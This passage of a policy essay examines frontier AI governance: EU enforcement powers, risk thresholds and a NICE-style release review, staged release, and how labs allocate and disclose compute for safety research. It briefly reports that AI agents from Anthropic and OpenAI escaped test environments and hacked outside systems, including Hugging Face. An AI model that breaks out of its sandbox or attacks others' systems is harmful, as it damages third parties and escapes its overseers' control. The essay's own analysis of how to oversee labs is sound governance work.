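The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. The power to restrict a model matters even more because it could change a release.

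The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* said that some lawyers thought a research exemption excluded such tests from the Act. If they are right, the Act would regulate a model's release but not tests like these, even when they harm outsiders.

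The nearest thing to an enforceable relevance condition comes from an older kind of law. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. A director who approved a release to please investors would be breaking that commitment. It is hard to police, because OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety decisions. By September 2026, the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to add a second such member within a year of the restructuring.

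None of these duties gives a person at risk the right to have an objection to a release heard and answered. The AI Act lets people and companies complain that a provider has broken it, but someone who thinks a lab has obeyed the law and still taken too great a risk cannot complain under the Act.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, found a similar gap in how American states govern their own use of AI. They read 49 documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. In one document, North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people an AI system may affect, but the document gives those people no right they can enforce. They distinguish an agency's duty, which its superiors can enforce, from a right that the affected person can invoke. They warn that inventories and published plans may win the public's trust before anyone can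 use them to correct a mistake.

The three state laws on frontier labs carry the same risk, since they mostly require labs to disclose information. Disclosure can be useful, but only if someone acts on it. Marketplace insurers have reported their refusals to the federal government since the 2015 plan year, but KFF found that the government had still not used the figures to oversee them.

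## Could a NICE-style assessment set a release threshold?

An appeal panel can rule that a lab misread its evidence, but it has no standard for judging a complaint that the risk is too high. NICE's committees have a cost-effectiveness threshold, and a release review modelled on NICE's appraisals would need an equivalent.

### From drug appraisal to release review

Most parts of an appraisal have an obvious counterpart, and labs already have some of them.

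| NICE appraisal | Release review | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A statement of the uses, harms and alternatives under review | Labs choose their own categories of harm |
| Company submission | The lab's safety case | Google DeepMind requires one at its critical levels, and OpenAI is working towards them |
| Academic critics | An outside evaluator | Reviews by METR, with the lab's permission |
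| Appraisal committee | A committee independent of the lab | The nearest thing is OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee |
| Cost-effectiveness threshold | A stated level of acceptable risk | Labs mostly use levels of capability instead |
| Managed access | Staged release | Restricted products such as Mythos |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A lab might start with the claim that offering a model on its own servers for a year will not make a biological attack significantly more likely. It would then split this into smaller claims, for example that its filters block nearly all dangerous requests and that thieves cannot steal the model. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attacks on the filters. A critic can then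 challenge a single weak claim, as the Liverpool academics did with Eisai's assumption that eribulin delayed the cancer's progression.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued early on that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI now accepts this as a goal for training, but warns that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) questions whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers developed the method for mature technical systems, and it is less useful when the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so a well-written one may give false confidence.

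Someone therefore has to look for what the lab has missed. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training include an internal version of this job. After a team writes its safety case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Labs could easily do the same for releases, though a dissenter employed by the lab is in a weaker position than the Liverpool academics, who did not work for Eisai. OpenAI has also backed two California bills that could make outside critics easier to find, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

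The committee would be the newer part of the process, and might include security engineers, biologists, people who run hospitals or power grids, and lay members. Like a NICE committee, it would question both the developer and the evaluator, and it could recommend a full release, a restricted release, a trial period or no release. But NICE's committees do not choose their own threshold, and a release committee would need one before it could start work.

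### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Labs' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Astra crossed one in September 2026. OpenAI concluded that the model, if suitably equipped, could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own. This threshold does not measure how likely anyone is to suffer an attack, which also depends on who can use the model, how many of those people want to do damage and how quickly defenders fix the flaws.

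A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A risk threshold is much closer to what NICE does than a capability threshold is, because NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold applies to a drug's effect on patients' health. A capability threshold is more like a rule about how strongly the drug binds to its target.

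Koessler and colleagues nevertheless advise labs to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They want labs to use risk thresholds to set the capability thresholds. A lab would first state how much risk is acceptable. It would then map the ways a model could lead to harm and work out how capable the model would have to be before the risk exceeded that limit. Reaching that level of capability would trigger extra safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use overall safety goals to decide which requirements to impose on power plants.

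Under this method, a lab would have to justify its threshold. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave less consideration to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it. It can also lead a lab to apply different standards to different dangers without realising it. If a lab's biology threshold allows ten times as much risk as its cybersecurity threshold, the lab is probably misdirecting some of its safety effort.

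A limit set in advance also makes it harder for a lab to decide, once it has a finished model to sell, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. But it gives the lab a strong reason to estimate the risk at just under the limit, such as 0.09% when the limit is 0.1%. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate between different assessors. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the pathogen, and so on through to releasing the pathogen. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to keep the total under the limit.

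Labs have been slow to adopt explicit limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. The reviewers pointed out that the developer would operate with some tolerance whether or not it wrote one down, and the same is true of every lab that releases a model.

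### What counts as a catastrophe

A limit on probability is of little use until someone defines the harm. A 0.1% chance of an accident that kills 50 people means an average of 0.05 deaths, while the same chance of a pandemic that kills five million means an average of 5,000.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident, the same figures as in California's SB 53. Anthropic declines to use any law's definition in its policy. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. An incident that killed 60 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

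OpenAI's wording also leaves out harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds of $1 million each, the victims would lose $1 billion, but no single incident would come near the limit.

OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for attacks with dangerous weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. But it gives no maximum probability when it explains how it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It promises "appropriate safety margins" and says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that attackers get around. They find that companies often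 leave it out.

Other industries do publish numerical risk limits. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, an airline flying a million hours a year would expect one such failure in a thousand years. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two limits, British safety law generally requires a company to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

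A committee could copy one of these numbers. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had copied theirs from other industries or countries. But the committee would have to choose which one. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits they cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances accept a risk of one in a million, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels treat one in a billion as unacceptable. The different activities may explain some of this gap, but it is too wide for anyone to claim that other industries have already found the right answer.

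### A worked example

The alternative to copying is to weigh the risk against the benefits, which is closer to what NICE does. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $2 billion a year to society, and that the model could contribute to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the committee cared only about the average result, the release would break even when the yearly chance of the catastrophe was:

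$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2%

Below 0.2% the benefits exceed the expected loss, and above it they don't. Now suppose that two credible teams study the model. One puts the chance at 0.001% a year and the other at 1%:

0.001% × $1 trillion = $10 million

1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The release is worth 200 times its cost under the first estimate but only a fifth of its cost under the second, so the committee can check every step of the arithmetic and still not know whether to approve the model.

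The estimates here differ by a factor of 1,000 and the limit lies between them, a situation NICE rarely faces. When NICE assessed eribulin, Eisai's figure and the one implied by the Liverpool team's corrections differed by a factor of about 2.3, and both were above NICE's limit, so the committee could refuse the drug whichever was right.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't help, because the decision depends on which average the committee uses. The ordinary average is about 0.5%, which gives an expected loss of $5 billion and a clear refusal. The geometric average, often used for numbers that differ by large factors, is about 0.03%, which gives an expected loss of roughly $300 million and a clear approval.

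The committee could instead ask how likely each team is to be right. If it gives the pessimists a one-in-five chance and the optimists the rest, the combined probability is almost exactly at the break-even point. If it were any more confident in the pessimists, it would have to refuse the release. This is more useful than asking which team is right, because a member who thinks the pessimists are probably wrong may still have to vote against the release.

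Better figures for the benefits would make little difference. If the release were worth $4 billion instead of $2 billion, the break-even probability would be 0.4%, still well inside the range of estimates. The committee should therefore focus on why the two teams disagree about the danger. If further tests lowered the pessimistic team's estimate to 0.1%, the assessment would favour release in monetary terms, because the expected loss would be at most $1 billion against a benefit of $2 billion.

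The arithmetic also assumes that a 0.2% chance of losing $1 trillion is no worse than a certain loss of $2 billion. Most people insure their houses because they prefer a small certain loss to a small chance of a large one, and a society that could not recover from the catastrophe has more reason for caution than a homeowner. A committee could allow for this by setting its limit well below the break-even point, but it could not calculate how far below.

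### What NICE has and labs lack

Release decisions have no common unit like the QALY, which lets NICE compare a cancer drug with a treatment for arthritis. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify the risk of one death, estimating aviation's benefits from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue can miss much of the value of a scientific advance. It could also count as benefits some things that are worth little to anyone outside the company. Harms are just as hard to add up, since a single model might help criminals steal money, expose private information and erode trust in elections. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little research on how to combine such different risks into one judgement.

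NICE also has data from trials. Eisai, for example, could show how long several hundred women had lived on two different drugs. But the chance of a catastrophe has to be estimated from a model of how one might happen, and small errors in such a model multiply. Suppose a biological attack has five steps, and assessors give each a 50% chance of success if the previous one succeeded. They would then estimate that the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. If the true figure for each step is 60%, the attack has about an 8% chance, so errors of ten percentage points at each step make the overall estimate too low by more than half.

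This kind of modelling is improving. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each step would succeed without AI, and uses test results to judge how much a model helps. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Cybercrime is a sensible place to start because attacks are frequent, so modellers can compare their estimates with real losses. They have almost no such data for engineered pandemics or loss of control over a model.

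The logic of NICE's threshold depends most on the NHS's fixed budget, because whatever the NHS spends on a new drug comes out of other patients' care. A lab that accepts a risk doesn't use up a fund that another lab might have needed, so it has no comparable basis for deciding when to stop. Regulators could create a budget by capping the total yearly risk from all frontier models. If the cap were 0.1% and one release would use half of it, the committee would have to ask whether a different model deserved that share more. American rules for rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. But that limit applies to each launch separately, while labs in rival countries would have to share a cap on all frontier models.

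Finally, NICE sees hundreds of similar cases every few years and can use later patient data to learn from its mistakes. A release committee would see at most a few dozen models in that time, each more capable than the last. Ten years without a catastrophe would also barely help the committee decide which team had been right. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time, and if it is 0.001%, they will do so almost every time.

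A committee could use something close to NICE's method for frequent harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, because labs can count the cases and compare one model with the next. For catastrophes, the committee could use the method to reject a model that fails on every credible estimate and approve one that passes on all of them, but it could not calculate a threshold for the models in between.

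### Deciding without one number

NICE uses a range for its threshold rather than a single number, and its committees deliberate about factors that the cost-effectiveness ratio leaves out. A release committee could adapt both practices.

An alternative to arguing about the right probability is to look for an option with tolerable results whichever estimate is correct. Ziosi and colleagues mention one such method, robust decision making, in which climate and disaster planners test each option against many possible futures. Suppose the lab in the earlier example could offer the model only to vetted organisations. This would bring $600 million of benefit a year and make the catastrophe a tenth as likely. The table shows the average yearly result of each option.

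| Option | If the optimists are right | If the pessimists are right |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | Gain of $1.99 billion | Loss of $8 billion |
| Release to vetted organisations | Gain of $0.6 billion | Loss of $0.4 billion |
| Withhold | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

Releasing the model to everyone could leave the committee $8 billion worse off than withholding it, while withholding it could mean missing a gain of almost $2 billion. The restricted release never leaves the committee more than about $1.4 billion worse off than the best choice would. Members who want to limit their worst mistake can therefore agree on the restricted release without agreeing on the probability.

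The result depends on how much the vetting helps. If it only halved the chance of a catastrophe, the restricted release would lose $4.4 billion on the pessimists' estimate, and withholding the model would be safer. But an outside evaluator can investigate how well vetting works more easily than it can estimate the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

The committee could also score each option on several criteria, such as benefits, safety and how easily the lab could reverse the decision, and then weight the scores. Members would have to state what they care about, but the total can hide the trade-off they are supposed to judge. If benefits and safety have equal weight, a model that scores ten for benefits and two for safety gets the same total as one that scores six for both. Many people would accept the second model and refuse the first. The committee could require a minimum score for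 safety, but that minimum would itself be a risk threshold.

Ziosi and colleagues caution that methods like these remain largely untested for frontier AI. The methods are more likely to be useful if the committee publishes how it used them. It might explain that it gave the pessimists' estimate a one-in-four weight because testers had broken the filters twice. The next lab could then show that nobody had broken its filters and ask for a lower weight, and the committee would have to agree or explain why the cases differed. A release threshold could develop gradually from these published decisions, as case law does.

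### Staged release

A lab could release a model on terms like those of managed access, under which the NHS pays for a promising drug while the company collects more data. The lab might offer the model to 200 vetted organisations for three months, under a published agreement that lists open questions, such as how often determined users get past the filters and whether security teams can fix flaws faster than attackers could find them. The agreement would specify who collects the data and which results would lead the lab to widen, maintain or end access.

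Labs have some of the processes this would need, including OpenAI's reviews between stages and Anthropic's application process for Mythos. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. 卜 explains that under OpenAI's training guidelines, a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A staged release could include the same kind of automatic stop, so that the lab would not have to decide during an incident whether to cut off its customers.

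A trial period gives good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones. If vetted users complete 10,000 sessions without a serious failure, the true rate is probably below three in 10,000. But if the public used the model 100 million times, a rate just under that limit could produce almost 30,000 failures. Vetted users also tend to behave well, so the trial would reveal little about what criminals might do. The lab would have to pay skilled attackers to test the model during the trial and to report near misses as well as harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting such data because it would make later risk estimates more reliable.

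Managed access differs from a staged model release in who bears the risk. A patient who takes an unproven cancer drug has agreed to try it, and NICE needs only a plausible chance that the drug is good value to let the trial period begin. A plausible chance that a model is safe should not be enough, because people outside the trial could suffer if it isn't. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the model had reached its first customers. The committee should therefore approve a first stage, including any testing inside the company, only if that stage would be acceptably safe on its own.

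Ending a stage would also be hard. A lab that withdrew a model would disappoint organisations that had spent months building products on it, and would lose the revenue they brought in. Both the lab and its customers would have an interest in calling the results good enough, so the committee should specify which results would end the trial before any customer gets access.

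## Could the same process decide how much computing power goes to safety?

A release committee can judge only the safety research that a lab has already done, and the amount done depends partly on how many chips the lab gives to it. A chip used for safety can't train the next model or serve customers, so the lab has to ration its chips. Unlike release decisions, this rationing has a fixed limit, as the NHS's budget does, because in any month a lab owns or rents a certain number of chips and has to turn down some of the people who want to use them.

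Chips for safety research can come from customers instead of the team building the next model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its chips among safety research, customers and capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI models more powerful. In Gan's model, taking chips from customers worsens their service but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capabilities research delays each capability, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but makes customers wait longer for better models.

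In Gan's main scenario, taking chips from customers and concentrating the safety work early lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. These figures depend on how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, which nobody knows. Gan also limited how long the lab could delay any capability, so the model can't show what a pause of several years would achieve.

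### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over those four years.

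Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team had not learned how to calculate its share, which might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

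OpenAI could have pointed out that three of the four years remained. The pledge was flawed as a public commitment because nobody outside the company could have shown before mid-2027 that OpenAI had broken it.

### Twenty per cent of what?

The words "secured to date" matter even more than the schedule. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute when it makes the pledge, and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The table compares 20% of the original stock with 20% of the lab's current stock.

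| Years since the pledge | Lab's stock | 20 units as a share of the stock | Units needed to keep the share at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 8% | 50 |
| 2 | 625 | 3.2% | 125 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1.3% | 313 |

The last row is 20 divided by 100 × 2.5³. After three years, a lab that kept its word under the first reading would give safety about a sixteenth of what the second reading requires. If the lab spread the original 20 units over four years, at 5 units a year, safety would get about 0.8% of all the compute it used in that time.

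Labs do grow quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier. By that estimate, OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the world's total.

A pledge of a fixed amount isn't necessarily bad. Twenty units may be all a small team can use, and "secured" could include chips a lab has ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger. But most people who heard "20%" in 2023 probably thought it meant a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for as long as the work lasted, and the company had no rule requiring it to correct them.

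### What labs disclose now

Anthropic published a figure for its safety compute in September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, and that research led by AI used about 12%.

Anthropic chose to measure compute because it shows where a developer is putting its effort and is, in the company's words, "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

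This figure is far more useful than a promise without a denominator, but one week is a small sample. A large training run that week would have lowered the share, and a gap between runs would have raised it. The figure also leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research used two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have had about 4% of the total. Five days earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. Effort includes people as well as chips, so both statements can be true, but a reader of the essay would probably have guessed a number higher than 6%.

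*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) covers an estimate OpenAI made in August. That 20% is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. It can't be compared with Anthropic's 6% either, because it measures the compute overhead of a safeguard in daily use, not research into better ones. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was three times as generous.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. It will try not to make a goal easier merely because it is falling short. The company hopes the Roadmap will force it to find resources for work that needs several teams and can conflict with its commercial priorities.

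In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. These goals were easy to grade, because it is clear whether a project has started, and they were easier to meet than a goal of making model weights hard to steal. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

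Goals of this kind have an advantage over a fixed share of compute, since a lab could use a fifth of its chips for safety and learn nothing. But if Anthropic misses a goal, outsiders will want to know whether the problem was hard or the team had too few chips. The policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "the allocation of sufficient resources" but gives no figure for what is sufficient.

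### What counts as safety work

Any published figure for safety's share of computing power depends on what the lab counts as safety, and much safety research also makes models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers, partly to make AI do what people want. The technique also helped turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. Teaching a model not to cheat on programming tasks makes it safer and also better at programming, which the lab can sell.

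A lab can exploit this overlap. If a government required labs to spend 20% of their research compute on safety, a lab spending 6% could comply without reallocating any compute. It could relabel about 15% of its capabilities research as work on reliability or honesty, and some of that relabelling would be defensible.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let a lab pass off capabilities research as something else. They would ignore activities that use little compute, since mistakes about those hardly matter. The simplest definition that no lab could evade would count everything a lab does as capabilities work, but then a limit on such work would leave no room for safety research either.

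Under a strict definition, a lab that had to meet a minimum share for safety would get no credit for research that helps with both safety and capabilities. It might then drop some of the most valuable safety work in favour of less important projects that are purely about safety. It would be better to require labs to meet the minimum with work that is plainly about safety and to report mixed work as a separate category, so that outsiders could see how much computing power it receives.

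### Minimum shares, caps and scorecards

Calls for a minimum share go well beyond what Anthropic reported. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. The LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a quarter of compute. The requirement would take effect when models reach a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, and would rise after that.

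The post gives reasons for both numbers that a critic can follow. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often takes at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The 205 points appear to come from a comparison of disasters. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 when the most damaging AI attack so far cost $3 billion to $6 billion, and the author assumes that danger doubles with every five points. Going from 169 to 205 is just over seven doublings, which multiplies the damage by about 150, to roughly the $700 billion cost of Chernobyl. The author admits that the doubling rule is heavily simplified. The 25% is no better supported, because the cost of a reactor's safety systems is a poor guide to how many chips alignment researchers can use. Still, a lab could dispute either number on its merits, which it couldn't do if the post had only asked for more computing power for safety.

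In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of compute used for capabilities research. Their hypothetical lab uses 66% of its compute to improve capabilities, 19% to serve customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Under a cap, the capabilities share falls to 20%, while the share for customers rises to 51% and the share for other research to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, though they doubt that a year would be enough.

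Customers give up computing power for safety in Gan's model, but they gain the most chips under Larsen and Dean's proposal. The two differ because Larsen and Dean want AI to arrive later, whereas Gan treats delay as a drawback to limit. A fair process would have to choose between these aims. If a lab published only the share of computing power it gives to safety, people would not know which aim it had chosen.

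Independent scorecards could put pressure on labs without a law. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks outside experts to grade AI companies on their safety practices, and the best grade in its July 2025 index was Anthropic's C+. A scorecard that included audited compute shares might influence where researchers choose to work. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. But the graders would need every lab to define safety compute the same way and divide it by the same total. Otherwise, a lab could improve its grade by choosing a more flattering definition or total.

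### Time as a safety resource

More chips can't replace the time engineers need to redesign a security system or wait for an experiment's results. In his September essay, Amodei argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that labs had to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. His essay of 30 November announced two steps in that direction.

Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model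 that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve the capabilities of later models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week pretraining pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because the rest of the company's research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter there wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the chips for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company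 would probably expose such a trick.

The 14-day wait should matter more if Anthropic keeps it up, because it would slow every round in which one model helps build the next. The table gives forecasts for both the 14-day wait and the longer one that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Milestone | With a 14-day wait | With a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
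| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks later | About 3.5 to 5 months later, with a 60- to 90-day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later, with a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a wait does so little because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress will accelerate. Still, none of the forecast delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei suggested in September would greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the shorter wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes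 that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its end, in which case the waits themselves would total 84 days.

Anthropic said it delayed the run to secure the weights and improve alignment. Six weeks of work on those could be worth a lot even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only the estimated 2 to 3 days. The value of that work depends on what the security and alignment teams finished before training began that they would not have finished without the delay. For the delay to count as safety spending, Anthropic would have to publish the standard that the January run must meet, and afterwards explain whether the run met it.

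### A fixed share or the next unit of compute

Economists would advise a lab to compare what the next block of chips would achieve in each use. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a lab that has done little safety research could cut the yearly chance of one by 0.01 percentage points by giving safety ten more units of compute. That reduction is worth $100 million a year on average. If the same ten units would bring customers $40 million of benefit, the lab should give them to safety. Once the lab has done the most promising safety experiments, ten more units might cut the chance by only 0.001 points, worth $10 million, and the lab should use them to serve customers instead. Because the best split depends on what more compute would achieve in each use, a rule that fixed safety's share at 20% would be right only by luck.

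The calculation also changes with events. A lab might find a new technique that needs enormous training runs, or lose half its safety researchers and have nobody to use the chips. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which could help more than extra chips if staffing was the main limit.

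Nobody can measure a change of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe, and the managers who estimate it also want to train the next model. A launch has a date and a revenue forecast, while the benefit of a safety experiment is uncertain and goes mostly to people outside the lab. Each refusal of a safety team's request for compute can therefore look reasonable when it is made. OpenAI's Superalignment team seems to have lost its compute through a series of such refusals, and the company's 20% pledge failed to prevent this because nobody had defined what the team was owed.

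Gan compared constant shares of computing power for safety chosen before and after a lab knows how well its safety research will work, and found that committing early did little harm except when safety work also advances capability. That exception is large because the two often overlap, which is another reason to report mixed work separately.

England's health service combines the two methods. The government sets the budget in advance, and NICE then judges each drug on what it adds. A lab could do the same by guaranteeing safety research a minimum share of its current compute and deciding case by case whether to give it more. The minimum would protect safety research when a launch is near, and the lab could still give more compute to a good idea.

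### Applying the four conditions

To meet the publicity condition, a lab would have to publish safety's share of compute, what it counts as safety, and the total used to calculate the share. A commitment such as "At least 10% of all the compute we use each quarter, excluding monitoring and mixed research" would be specific enough for an outsider to catch a broken promise. In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have labs report every two weeks and describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random and weighted by the compute they used. If a project counted as safety turned out to be a faster coding assistant, readers would have grounds to doubt the total.

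The lab would also have to give reasons for the share it chose. A stranger could accept that the lab has too few researchers to use more chips, or that it has evidence it would learn little from further experiments. Customers' desire for faster answers is relevant too, but the lab would have to explain why their convenience outweighs the danger to people who are not customers. It couldn't justify giving safety 6% just because safety got 6% last year.

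To allow for revision, the lab should name in advance the events that would reopen the decision. These might include a model crossing a release threshold, a serious incident, a missed Roadmap goal or a capability score like the one ptd suggests. Appeals would work best if they came from the lab's own safety researchers, who know which experiments they had to abandon. If management refused a team's request for chips, the team could appeal to a board committee within, say, two weeks. The lab could publish how many requests it had refused and how much compute they involved. If OpenAI had done this in 2023, the public wouldn't have needed anonymous sources to learn that Superalignment was short of compute. Outside groups could challenge the definition and the minimum share once a year, while mistakes would still be easy to fix.

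Enforcement needs an auditor who can see how the lab uses its chips. Dean and Larsen propose that labs log every job with its owner, purpose and hours of chip time, and that a third party check the resulting disclosure. They want the disclosure included first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in the company's financial reports, so that a false figure would carry legal liability. A lab could still misclassify work or hide it on computers it rents elsewhere, and executives might not know that their staff were doing so.

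Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures, even if a lab tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is larger than the 4% that safety and similar research receive in their example. In that case, auditors could tell whether a lab had cut capabilities research from 66% of its chips to 20%, but not whether it had raised safety research from 4% to 8%.

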